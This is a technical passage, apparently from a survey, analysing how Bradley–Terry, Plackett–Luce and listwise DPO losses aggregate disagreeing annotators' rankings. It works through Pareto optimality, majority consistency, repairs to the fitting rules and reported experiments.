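In the example, (3, 1) points 18° above the horizontal axis and (−2, −1) points nearly the opposite way. The cone runs clockwise from the first to the second, through the lower half of the plane. The PL parameter points 41° above the axis and the pairwise parameter 27° above it, so both lie outside the cone. The directions that all the voters like fill an arc of only 8°, which contains the step from c to c′.

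The PL parameter lies further outside the cone because response a is one voter's last choice and b is nobody's. The PL fit therefore raises b relative to a, which turns θ upwards and away from the cone.

An error of 0.04 between near-copies matters because the model will also score new responses, and the reward changes in proportion to the features. Suppose a new response is at (0.8, −2), twenty times as far from c in the same direction. All three voters would prefer it to c, by 0.4 on their own scales, but the PL fit gives it a reward of −0.82 and the pairwise fit gives it −0.20.

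#### Neither fit is always the safer one

Moving c′, and sometimes the voters' parameters, can change which fit fails while every voter submits exactly the same ranking as before.

| Features of c′ | Voters' parameters | r(c′) − r(c), pairwise fit | r(c′) − r(c), PL fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.04, −0.10) | (3, 1) twice, (−2, −1) | −0.010 | −0.041 |
| (0.12, −0.30) | (3, 1) twice, (−2, −1) | +0.006 | −0.080 |
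| (−0.035, 0.05) | (4, 3) twice, (−3, −2) | −0.003 | +0.013 |

In the second row, c′ is three times as far from c, so the unanimous comparison influences θ more, enough to correct the pairwise fit but not the PL fit. In the third row, the direction the voters agree on lies on the other side. The upward turn that took the PL fit outside the cone in the earlier rows now keeps it inside, so only the pairwise fit overrules the voters.

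So when rewards are linear, choosing between the two likelihoods does not guarantee that unanimous preferences are respected. Which likelihood fails depends on the features, so a developer cannot identify it from the rankings alone.

### Disagreement limits the size of the reward

Hollender and Kraiczy describe the problem as one of a limited budget. When voters disagree about a comparison, a large reward difference in either direction produces a large loss for the voters who prefer the other option. If the disputed comparisons cover all directions in feature space, they limit the length of θ even without an explicit constraint. The fit then uses this limited length where it reduces the loss most, on comparisons that are frequent or involve large feature differences.

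Their example has a single voter with parameter (ε, 1), where 0 < ε < 1. The responses are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−δ, δ) for a very small δ, and the voter ranks them a–c–b. If θ must have length 1, the best choice is close to (1, 0), because the comparisons with a dominate the loss. This puts c below b, contradicting the only voter. The PL loss behaves the same way. As δ shrinks, it approaches log(exp(θ₁) + 2) − θ₁ + log 2, where θ₁ is the first entry of θ, and this is smallest at (1, 0).

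With free rewards, regularising with a small penalty on squared rewards preserves PO on every profile, but with linear rewards, the usual penalty on the length of θ can break PO even for one annotator with perfectly consistent preferences.

### More flexible rewards do not remove the problem

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that even with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree d, some profile makes the pairwise fit violate PO and PMC. The profile has three voters and d(d + 1) + 2 responses (8 for degree 2), each described by two features. The result holds for any strictly convex, differentiable loss that is bounded below and increasing at zero.

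They first merge two responses into one and find the best free rewards for the resulting set. They then position the responses so that exactly one polynomial of degree d produces those rewards. Finally, they move the two merged responses slightly apart, in a direction that every voter likes but that lowers the reward the polynomial assigns.

A similar construction works for neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs). For every width of at least 2, PO can still fail under some limit on the size of the network's parameters. This proof covers only PO. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers of a fixed architecture.

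In both cases the number of responses grows with the flexibility of the model. A model flexible enough to give every response in the data its own reward would restore the guarantee for free rewards. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that a linear reward with d features can express any ranking of up to d + 1 responses in general position. A model with thousands of features can therefore express any ranking of four such responses to one prompt. The conflicts arise because thousands of prompts share the same parameters.

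#### What PL would need

Several parts of the polynomial proof carry over to the PL loss directly. The best free rewards are still unique, the argument about which polynomials fit them doesn't depend on the loss, and the final step needs only continuity.

The ordering of the free rewards does not carry over. The two groups of voters rank almost every pair in opposite ways, and Hollender and Kraiczy show that the best pairwise rewards then follow the majority's order. They rely on this order when they position the responses. The PL rewards can break it. Suppose two voters rank a first and b second, and the third ranks b second to last and a last. With the weights scaled to sum to 1, the PL maximum condition gives

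3/w(b) = 2/w(a) + 2/(1 − w(a)),

so b gets the higher reward whenever w(a) is below 1/3. With eight responses, w(a) cannot exceed 2/9. The construction for degree 2 therefore fails for PL when the voters split two to one. A larger majority or different positions might repair it, but we know of no proof. We would still expect the result to hold, since the budget argument applies to the PL loss just as well.

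### Spreading the comparisons evenly

Balancing the comparisons might fix this problem. Hollender and Kraiczy consider an idealised dataset in which the difference in features between the two responses always has the same length and is equally likely to point in any direction. They prove that linear rewards then satisfy PO for a broad class of pairwise losses that includes BT, provided that at least two voters have different directions. The guarantee also covers pairs of responses that nobody has compared.

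The pairwise fit can violate PO again if the directions are uniform but the lengths follow an ellipse, so that comparisons are slightly longer along one axis. Developers can make the lengths equal by rescaling each pair's difference vector before computing the loss. To cover directions evenly, they may have to reweight the comparisons or collect more.

The main step of the proof is to show that a voter's average loss falls as θ turns towards that voter's parameter without changing length. If θ lies outside the cone, we can turn it towards all the voters at once, which lowers every voter's loss. Hollender and Kraiczy prove the main step by matching up directions of single comparisons, so lists need a separate argument.

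For records of favourites the argument is short. Suppose the features of the K responses are independent draws from a distribution that favours no direction. The loss for one list is the logarithm of the total weight minus the reward of the favourite. Averaged over lists, the first part depends only on the length of θ. In the second part, the favourite's average features point along the voter's own parameter. The average loss is therefore

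g(‖θ‖) − m · ⟨θ, v̄⟩,

where g is some function, m is a positive constant and v̄ is the average of the voters' parameters after each is scaled to length 1. For any given length, the best θ points along v̄, which lies in the cone, so PO holds.

Whole rankings are harder to handle, because the later totals contain only responses that the voter has not yet picked, and these have smaller components along the voter's parameter. If the features are independent standard normal variables, an integration by parts shows that, as θ turns towards the voter's parameter, the later totals fall on average while the rewards of the picks rise. The main step then holds for the full-ranking PL fit too, and the rest of the proof still works. We have not found a proof for other distributions.

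Real lists are far from this ideal. Responses to one prompt share its topic and come from similar models, so their features differ mostly in a few directions. Developers also can't rescale each pair's difference vector in a list, because the PL formula has no separate vector for each pair. It gives each response a single reward, which enters every total.

The favourites fit still violates PMC in the idealised setting. If slightly more than half of the voters have one parameter and the rest have another, PMC requires θ to point exactly along the first, and θ must jump to the second when the majority changes. The favourites fit gives an average of the two directions, weighted by group size. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that PMC is desirable here, and we agree. When the comparisons cover every direction, PMC gives a minority no influence on the direction of the reward.

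### Repairs that change the rule

#### Fitting to majority votes

Ge and colleagues prove that fitting to majority labels restores PMC with linear rewards, for any nondecreasing loss ℓ that takes values below ℓ(0). If a parameter produces the majority ranking, multiplying it by a large enough number brings the loss arbitrarily close to its lower limit. A parameter that produces any other ranking gets at least one pair wrong, so its loss is at least ℓ(0) − inf ℓ above that limit.

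The same argument works with the PL loss if the developer fits it to the majority ranking as a single list. The loss can approach zero if the rewards put the items in that order. Otherwise it is at least log 2, because at some stage the item picked is no more likely than another remaining item, so its probability is at most 1/2.

Xiao and colleagues proved that the majority-vote objective also satisfies PO with free rewards. With linear rewards it fails PO, as does every rule that uses only the direction of each majority. Ge and colleagues prove this with nine responses in four dimensions. Eight lie on the axes, at distance 1 from the origin in each direction, and the ninth, c*, lies at (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). A majority prefers c* to every other response, but no linear reward can rank c* first. If m is the largest absolute value among the entries of θ, the reward of c* is at most 0.8m, and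 one of the other eight always has reward m.

Some response must therefore rank above c*. For any such response, some profile of five voters has the same majorities, but all five prefer c* to that response. A rule that cannot distinguish a majority of three from a majority of five still ranks the response above c* in that profile, overruling a unanimous preference.

To use listwise data, this method needs several voters' rankings of the same responses, and it treats them only as votes on pairs. It discards the size of each majority and all the information PL takes from the order of the picks.

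#### Leximax Copeland subject to PO

Ge and colleagues' own rule keeps both the direction of majorities and the list of unanimous pairs. It fills the ranking from the top. First place goes to the response with the most majority wins among those that some linear reward can rank first while respecting every unanimous preference. The rule then fills second place the same way, with first place fixed, and so on. Checking whether a suitable reward exists means solving a linear program for a θ with r(a) at least r(b) + 1 for every required pair, and for m responses the rule needs on the order of m² of these programs. Ge and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies PO, PMC and majority consistency. Raising the winner in somebody's ranking also never makes it lose.

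In the four-response example, the rule returns the ranking a–b–c′–c. Any θ that produces this ranking will do, so the sizes of the rewards have no meaning. In RLHF the gaps between rewards affect later training, so a developer would still need a way to choose them.

In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) tested the rule against the linear BT fit on the six-response counterexample. In the simulation, 60% of the voters had parameter (1, 1) and 40% had (−1, 0), with ε = 0.01 and δ = 2. Each pair received between 5 and 2,000 noisy comparisons, and Rawat ran every setting with 30 random seeds.

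With 2,000 comparisons per pair, the BT fit violated PO and PMC on every seed. Its violation rates rose with more data, as expected when the error is in the fit's limit rather than in the sampling. Leximax Copeland subject to PO never violated PO, and with 100 or more comparisons per pair it never violated PMC either. Both methods most often ranked the same response first, so the worse-off group got the same utility from the top response under either method.

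Because the simulation uses the theorem's counterexample, it does not show how often BT fails in practice. It also seems to favor the Copeland rule. Each group's reward for c′ is 0.01 higher than its reward for c. If the noise scale of 50 multiplies this difference, as is usual, each group labels the pair correctly only about 62% of the time, so five labels per pair could not reliably reveal the unanimous preference. Yet the Copeland rule satisfies PO every time even with five labels per pair, which suggests that it received the unanimous pair as an input.

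The same difficulty would arise with real data. Ge and colleagues point out that the rule needs only the unanimous pairs and the direction of each majority, not complete rankings, and that a developer can estimate these by sampling. A sample can estimate a majority well, but a single careless annotator removes a pair from the unanimous list, and a small sample wrongly adds others. Complete rankings from every voter supply both kinds of information directly, but records of favourites don't, because they contain no comparisons among the responses a voter passed over.

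#### Allowing small departures from linearity

The Copeland rule can also return nothing, because it requires a linear reward that respects every unanimous preference, and one is guaranteed to exist only if the voters' own rankings are linear. Nasipuri and colleagues don't assume linear rankings. They add a separate correction to each response's linear reward, and find the smallest total correction that puts every unanimous pair and every majority pair in the right order by a fixed margin. If the majority preferences contain cycles, they first break them by removing some majority pairs, but never a unanimous pair. They then solve the whole problem with one linear program, and the corrected rewards satisfy PO and PMC on any profile.

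The corrections cannot be used for a new response, so only the linear part can score it. A second version of the program therefore also penalizes every pair that the linear part alone fails to order by the margin.

Nasipuri and colleagues tested this version on data from the Habermas Machine, a system for finding common ground in political discussions. For each question, five people ranked the same four statements written by a language model. The table gives the percentage of pairs that the linear part gets wrong, first among unanimous and majority pairs together, then among unanimous pairs alone.

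| Questions | Features | All pairs, new method | All pairs, linear BT | Unanimous pairs, new method | Unanimous pairs, linear BT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 768 | 1.4% | 17.5% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| 500 | 500 | 13.3% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 3.3% |
| 500 | 150 | 23.5% | 25.7% | 9.3% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 100 | 14.5% | 23.4% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 25 | 28.0% | 31.3% | 13.7% | 14.9% |

The new method makes fewer errors overall in every reported setting. On unanimous pairs, the linear BT fit does better in five of the nine settings, three of which are in the table. We would expect this from the two objectives. In the BT loss, a unanimous pair has a surplus of five votes, while a three-to-two majority has a surplus of one. The linear program applies the same penalty to a shortfall on either pair, so it will violate a unanimous preference if that lets it satisfy two narrow majorities.

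The percentages describe the rankings the researchers used for fitting, so they do not show how either method would order new statements. The BT fit may also have been at a disadvantage, because the optimiser ran for at most 100 steps and kept every entry of θ between −1 and 1. By the budget argument, such a limit can itself cause violations.

This repair is the least demanding for listwise data. It needs several voters to rank the same responses to each prompt, but no comparisons between prompts, and it tolerates cycles. If each prompt has only one annotator, every pair is unanimous, and the method tries to reproduce each list.

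#### Keeping the PL likelihood and adding constraints

All of these methods reduce the rankings to pairs. A developer who wants to keep the PL likelihood could instead maximise it subject to r(a) ≥ r(b) + η whenever everyone prefers a to b, where η is a small margin. Ge and colleagues suggest adding PO as a constraint to other rules, though they do not consider PL. The constraints are linear and the log-likelihood is concave, so the problem is still convex, like the original fit. It has a solution whenever some linear reward respects all the unanimous preferences.

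In the four-response example with a very small margin, the constrained PL maximum is near θ = (0.815, 0.326). The reward of a falls slightly, that of b falls by more than half, and c′ ends up just above c. The constraint therefore also restores the majority ranking, a–b–c′–c, in this example. But if the features can express every ranking, the unconstrained PL fit already satisfies PO, so the constraints have no effect when the margin is small enough, and the fit overrides the same majorities as it does with free rewards.

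Adding PO as a constraint can also destroy separability, the property that two groups producing the same ranking still produce it when combined. Ge and colleagues show that the Kemeny rule, restricted to rankings that a linear reward can express, is separable for whole rankings. This rule can violate PO, and it is no longer separable if PO is imposed. The PL fit is not separable even with free rewards, so it has no such property for the constraint to destroy. The practical obstacle is again the list of unanimous pairs, which a developer can compile only for responses that the same voters ranked together.

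## Listwise direct preference optimization as an aggregation rule

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the language model directly to the comparisons, instead of first fitting a reward model and then training the language model on its rewards. A developer who applies DPO to several people's rankings still aggregates those rankings, so the choice between Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce matters here too.

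### The language model as its own reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual second stage of RLHF. Let π(y) be the probability that the language model, or policy, gives response y to a prompt x, and let π_ref(y) be the probability under the reference policy from which training starts. The best policy reweights the reference by the exponential of the reward, as in the opening section, but β now sets the penalty on drift, so a small β means strong training:

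π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response. But we can solve the equation for the reward instead:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z(x).

The first term is the implicit reward, s(y). If β is 0.1 and training doubles a response's probability, its implicit reward is 0.1 · log 2, or about 0.07. The second term is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels in the BT model, which depends only on differences in reward. The loss for one comparison is therefore −log σ(s(winner) − s(loser)). Minimising this loss doesn't require a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

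### The constant cancels at every stage of PL

For a ranking y₁, …, y_K, we put the same expression for the reward into the PL formula. The exponential of β log Z(x) is Z(x)^β, so stage k has probability

Z(x)^β · exp(s(y_k)) / [Z(x)^β · exp(s(y_k)) + … + Z(x)^β · exp(s(y_K))].

All the responses answer the same prompt, so the factor Z(x)^β appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. It cancels at each stage, which leaves the loss

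−Σ log [exp(s(y_k)) / (exp(s(y_k)) + … + exp(s(y_K)))], summed over the stages k.

We call this PL-DPO. With two responses, it reduces to pairwise DPO. Rafailov and colleagues derive it in an appendix but report no experiments with it, as Liu, Qin and colleagues point out in *LiPO* (2024). *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) equates it with ListMLE, a loss from 2008 for training search engines and other ranking systems.

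Now suppose the policy is unrestricted, so that it can give the responses any probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference gives every response a positive probability, each reward function has exactly one policy whose implicit rewards match it up to a constant per prompt. Minimising the PL-DPO loss over all policies is therefore the same problem as fitting PL with free rewards. If w(y) is the fitted PL weight, then (π(y)/π_ref(y))^β is proportional to w(y), and

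π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · w(y)^(1/β).

The implicit rewards have the same order as the full-ranking PL fit, so PL-DPO satisfies PO on complete rankings and fails on the same majorities as that fit. By the same argument, pairwise DPO orders implicit rewards by Borda score. If the policy is log-linear (the logarithm of each probability is a linear function of features plus a constant), the implicit rewards are linear, and both PL-DPO and pairwise DPO can overrule a unanimous preference.

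### Profile A as a policy

In profile A, 17 voters rank x–y–z and 8 rank y–z–x. The full-ranking PL fit gives y 1.07 times the weight of x. Rafailov and colleagues use β = 0.1 by default, which raises this ratio to the tenth power, or 1.93. With a uniform reference, the resulting policies are:

| Loss | β | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL-DPO | 0.1 | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Pairwise DPO | 0.1 | 65% | 35% | 0% |
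| PL-DPO | 0.5 | 45% | 52% | 3% |
| Pairwise DPO | 0.5 | 52% | 46% | 2% |

The two fits give similar rewards. The reward for y is 0.066 higher than for x under PL and 0.063 lower under the pairwise fit, but at β = 0.1 that is enough to halve or double how often the model gives the majority's favourite. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.5 for summarisation. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes a different target, a policy that reproduces the PL model's choice probabilities. That policy is proportional to the PL weights, without the power 1/β, and would give y 46%, x 43% and z about 12%. Under such a target, the order of two close rewards would matter much less.

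A non-uniform reference can reverse the order of the probabilities. Suppose the starting model gives x 60% and the other two 20% each. PL-DPO with β = 0.1 then produces a policy with x at 61% and y at 39%. The implicit reward is still higher for y, whose probability has almost doubled while that of x has barely changed. The policy still ranks x above y, as the majority does, but only because x was more than 1.93 times as likely as y under the starting model.

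Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, note that under DPO, ranking responses by reward often gives a different order from ranking them by likelihood. SimPO, a later method, avoids this mismatch by dropping the reference model and using the average log-probability per token as the reward. Çağatan and Akgün show that the core of SimPO follows from replacing the penalty for drifting from the reference with an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to assuming a uniform reference.

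#### A stabilising term that also counts votes

The DPO losses determine only the probability ratios between ranked responses. A policy can shift most of its probability to an unranked response without changing the loss, as long as the ratios among x, y and z stay the same. Developers therefore often add the negative log-likelihood of the preferred response to the loss. *GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) found that without this term, the implicit rewards of preferred responses fell substantially under all four multi-response losses tested.

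When voters disagree, this term is also an aggregation rule. On its own, with an unrestricted policy, it gives each response a probability equal to its share of first places. If we add it to PL-DPO on profile A with a coefficient of 1 and keep β at 0.1, the probability of x rises from 34% to about 68%. The added term outweighs the PL loss because β scales down the PL loss's gradient. So a term that developers add for stability can decide whether the majority's favourite wins.

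### The rule behind each loss

The PRO method, from *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023), uses the full PL likelihood. Like SimPO, PRO has no reference policy and takes the average log-probability per token as the reward. With free rewards, its ranking loss ranks responses in the same order as the full-ranking PL fit. The probabilities of whole responses need not follow that order, since a long response can have a higher average per token and still be far less likely as a whole. PRO also adds the log-likelihood of the top response, with a coefficient of 0.05 · (K − 1)². The coefficient is 0.05 for pairs and 2.45 for lists of eight, so longer lists give first places more influence.

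Softmax-DPO, which comes from recommender systems, keeps only the first stage of PL:

−log [exp(s(y₁)) / (exp(s(y₁)) + … + exp(s(y_K)))].

*STAIF* uses the same loss, which is the best-of-K fit with implicit rewards. This loss follows plurality when every voter sees the whole list. On profile A, the weights are 0.68 for x and 0.32 for y, and at β = 0.1 the policy outputs x more than 99.9% of the time. The two losses with a PL derivation therefore produce nearly opposite policies from the same 25 rankings.

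Some losses take a set of good responses and a set of bad ones. Multi-Preference Optimization (MPO), which Leng and colleagues compare with other losses, minimises −log of the good set's share of the total weight. If each response's reward can be set freely and there are many voters, this maximises the product of the shares that voters' good sets receive. If 60% of voters approve only *a* and 40% only *b*, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, but with β = 0.1 the resulting policy produces response *a* 98% of the time. *Mult-DPO* (2026) starts from the PL probability that all the good responses rank above the bad ones, summed over the unknown orders within each set. It replaces this probability with a multinomial likelihood that is easier to compute and never larger than the original.

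#### LiPO's weighted pairs

Liu and colleagues propose LiPO-λ, which splits each list into pairs but weights them unequally. Its loss is

Σ |G_i − G_j| · |1/log(1 + τ_i) − 1/log(1 + τ_j)| · log(1 + exp(s_j − s_i)),

summed over pairs in which i has the higher label. G_i is 2 to the power of i's label, minus 1, and τ_i is i's place in the model's current order. For lists ranked by people, the label is the share of the list that the response beats, which with three responses is 2/3, 1/3 or 0.

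The first factor gives more influence to voters who place two responses far apart. In profile A, the majority for x over y shrinks from 68% of the votes to 54% of the weight, because the minority ranks y first and x last. The second factor depends on the model. It weights comparisons with z nearly four times as heavily for whichever of x and y is currently first. Both do well against z, so the leader tends to stay ahead. The loss therefore has two stable solutions in profile A, one with x ahead by about 0.02 and one with y ahead by about 0.03. Which one training reaches can depend on the starting order. In profile C, where x has only 60% of the first places, y comes first from any starting order.

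Liu and colleagues also test a softmax loss that compares the model's choice probabilities with each response's share of the labels. When the human rankings are complete and the rewards are unconstrained, the fitted weights are proportional to the Borda scores. The loss therefore ranks responses in the same order as the pairwise fit, even though it is listwise.

Pairwise DPO can also differ from Borda, depending on how the developer picks the pairs. Drawing one pair at random from each ranking only adds noise to the all-pairs loss, but Leng and colleagues describe pairing the best response with the worst as common practice. In profile A, this pairing gives 17 wins for x over z and 8 for y over x. Because y never loses, its implicit reward grows without limit, and the policy moves entirely to y, the minority's favourite.

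| Loss with free rewards | Share of x in profile A, β = 0.1 | PO | Majority consistency | PMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PL (PL-DPO) | 34% | yes | no | no |
| All pairs (pairwise DPO) | 65% | yes | no | no |
| Best against the rest (softmax-DPO) | over 99.9% | ties possible | yes | no |
| Softmax with label shares | 57% | yes | no | no |
| Weighted pairs (LiPO-λ) | 55% or 43% | open | no | no |
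| Best against worst only | 0% | ties possible | no | no |

The table assumes complete rankings, a uniform reference and no extra likelihood term. PO is open for LiPO-λ. The swap argument fails because exchanging the rewards of two responses also changes the weights on their comparisons with all the others, and we have found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

### Robustness to wrong labels

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, propose a version of PL-DPO for unreliable rankings. For each list, an imagined adversary may move a share ρ of the probability from the recorded ranking to any other rankings. Training minimises the worst loss the adversary can cause, which Wu and colleagues prove is

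(1 − ρ) · (PL loss of the recorded ranking) + ρ · (PL loss of the worst ranking).

The worst ranking lists the responses from the lowest implicit reward to the highest. If a response stands directly above one with a lower reward, swapping the two changes only one denominator. That denominator grows because it now includes the higher-reward response instead of the lower-reward one, which lowers the ranking's likelihood. Repeating such swaps puts the responses in ascending order of reward. Sorting therefore finds the worst case without trying all K! rankings.

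For log-linear policies and fixed lists, the objective is convex, and Wu and colleagues prove that stochastic subgradient descent comes within ε of its minimum after a number of samples proportional to 1/ε². If the current policy generates the lists, the objective is no longer convex, and they prove only convergence to a nearly stationary point. Both results concern how fast training reaches a solution, and neither establishes how that solution orders responses when voters disagree.

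We can work out part of that order. The second term depends on the sizes of the rewards but not on which response has which, so it acts as a penalty on spread. By the swap argument, the robust fit never reverses a unanimous preference, though a large ρ can turn one into a tie. The fit can also tie two responses when a majority prefers one of them. If there are only two responses, the majority's favourite gets a higher reward only if its share of the votes exceeds 1/(2(1 − ρ)), which is 52.6% for ρ = 0.05 and 55.6% for ρ = 0.1.

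On profile A, x and y tie once ρ reaches about 0.04, until ρ is large enough to affect z as well. With ρ = 0.05 and a uniform reference, the policy outputs x and y half the time each. This is arguably better than outputting y 66% of the time, and it happens because the method treats the voters' near-balance as possible error. On profile C, the same ρ leaves y first. The method gives a minority no extra influence, because the adversary's ranking is the reverse of the model's current order and need not resemble any voter's.

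### Listwise against pairwise in experiments

Wu and colleagues compared the losses on UltraFeedback, with four responses per prompt. They corrupted the training rankings in two ways and measured agreement with clean test rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 on average for random ones. The table shows their results for two Qwen3 models, with either none or all of the training rankings corrupted.

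| Model | Training rankings | Pairwise DPO | PL-DPO | Robust PL, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Clean | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.276 |
| 0.6B | Closest neighbours swapped | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.262 |
| 0.6B | Wrong response moved to first | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.154 |
| 8B | Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| 8B | Closest neighbours swapped | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| 8B | Wrong response moved to first | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

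On clean labels, PL-DPO did slightly worse than the pairwise baseline with the small model and better with the large one, where it ordered about 68% of pairs correctly against the baseline's 66%. Its clearest advantage came when every training ranking had the wrong response in first place. The experimental design favours PL-DPO in that condition, because the baseline used only comparisons between a chosen and a rejected response, whereas the PL loss still used the correct order of the other three. The robust version helped most in the same condition, but with ρ = 0.1 it did worse than ordinary PL-DPO.

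In a second experiment, the policy generated its own responses and a fixed reward model ranked them. The policy's win rate was how often GPT-4 preferred its answer to the dataset's chosen one. Without the robust term, increasing the number of responses per prompt from two to four lowered the win rate from 7.8% to 5.9% for the small model and from 25.0% to 23.8% for the large one. With the robust term (ρ = 0.05), the same increase raised the win rate from 7.1% to 9.4% for the small model and from 27.7% to 28.9% for the large one.

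Leng and colleagues offer a better test of whether the form of the loss matters, because their multi-response losses all used the same groups. For offline training, a reward model scored responses from several language models, and the best and worst formed the good and bad sets. The groups had 16 responses, or 8 for the largest model. The online run grouped responses by whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct. All runs included the likelihood term. The average benchmark scores were:

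| Model and setting | One random pair | All good–bad pairs | Softmax-DPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, offline | 32.8 | 31.8 | 32.8 | 32.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B, offline | 48.5 | 52.0 | 50.9 | 51.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, offline | 56.5 | 59.6 | 58.4 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, online, mathematics only | 45.7 | 46.6 | 47.3 | 47.6 |

Using more responses than a single pair helped in three of the four settings. On Gemma, no group loss beat the single pair on the overall average, although Leng and colleagues call the improvement consistent. The gap also narrowed when the single pair was the best and worst responses. Splitting the group into pairs did better than softmax-DPO in two settings and worse in two. The gains seem to come from using more of the data, and we see little sign that a listwise loss makes better use of it than pairs do. The experiment did not test the full PL likelihood.

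Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment*, compared pairwise DPO with PL-DPO by training LLaMA2-7B on programming questions from StackExchange. On their measure of whether the model picks the preferred answer, PL-DPO scored 0.257 and pairwise DPO scored 0.250. PL-DPO scored slightly lower on the other three measures, including reward (0.170 against 0.173). These differences are too small and mixed to support their conclusion that listwise ranking outperforms pairwise comparison.

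The earlier PRO results show larger differences, but these are harder to attribute to the listwise loss. On the original dataset, with two responses per prompt, PRO had a reward score of 55.4 and DPO had 52.8. PL and BT are identical for pairs, so this gap must come from other differences between the methods, such as PRO's lack of a reference model or its added likelihood term. Adding a third response from Alpaca put DPO slightly ahead, 59.3 to 58.7, while adding one from ChatGPT put PRO ahead, 68.0 to 64.1.

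*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) reports a clearer gain. With Llama 3.2 1B, its method averages 46.2 across six benchmarks, compared with 43.7 for DPO. But the method's loss fits a target distribution over the whole list and is not a PL likelihood, so the result is only weak evidence about PL-DPO.

### Most of these lists have one voter

In these experiments, a single judge usually supplied the ranking for each prompt. Liu and colleagues had a reward model compare eight responses, Song and colleagues re-sorted their longer lists with a reward model, and Leng and colleagues used a reward model or a check of the final answer. *STAIF* creates its labels by generating bad responses from instructions with some constraints removed or inverted. StackExchange scores come from many people, but the site has already added up their votes.

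With one ranking per prompt and a small penalty, both DPO forms reproduce the list, as the reward fits do. Without a penalty, an unrestricted policy would put all its probability on the top response, whatever the value of β. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* cites Xu and Kankanhalli's result that when preferences are nearly deterministic, a small change in one can greatly alter what PL or BT predicts for others, but PL is strictly less sensitive. This is a reason to prefer PL for such lists, though it doesn't concern fairness between voters.

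The aggregation has usually happened earlier, when the developer trained the judge. In Liu and colleagues' pipeline, the reward model estimates the probability that each response beats each of the others, and a response's label is the average of its winning probabilities. If these estimates match the annotators' vote shares, the labels are Borda scores divided by a constant. On profile A, these labels would rank x first by a narrow margin, and PL-DPO trained on that one list would also rank x first. PL-DPO trained on the 25 original rankings puts y first. Sorting the labels also discards the size of the gaps between them. As Liu and colleagues point out, a PL loss treats labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, so the policy can learn a firm preference from a nearly even split among annotators.
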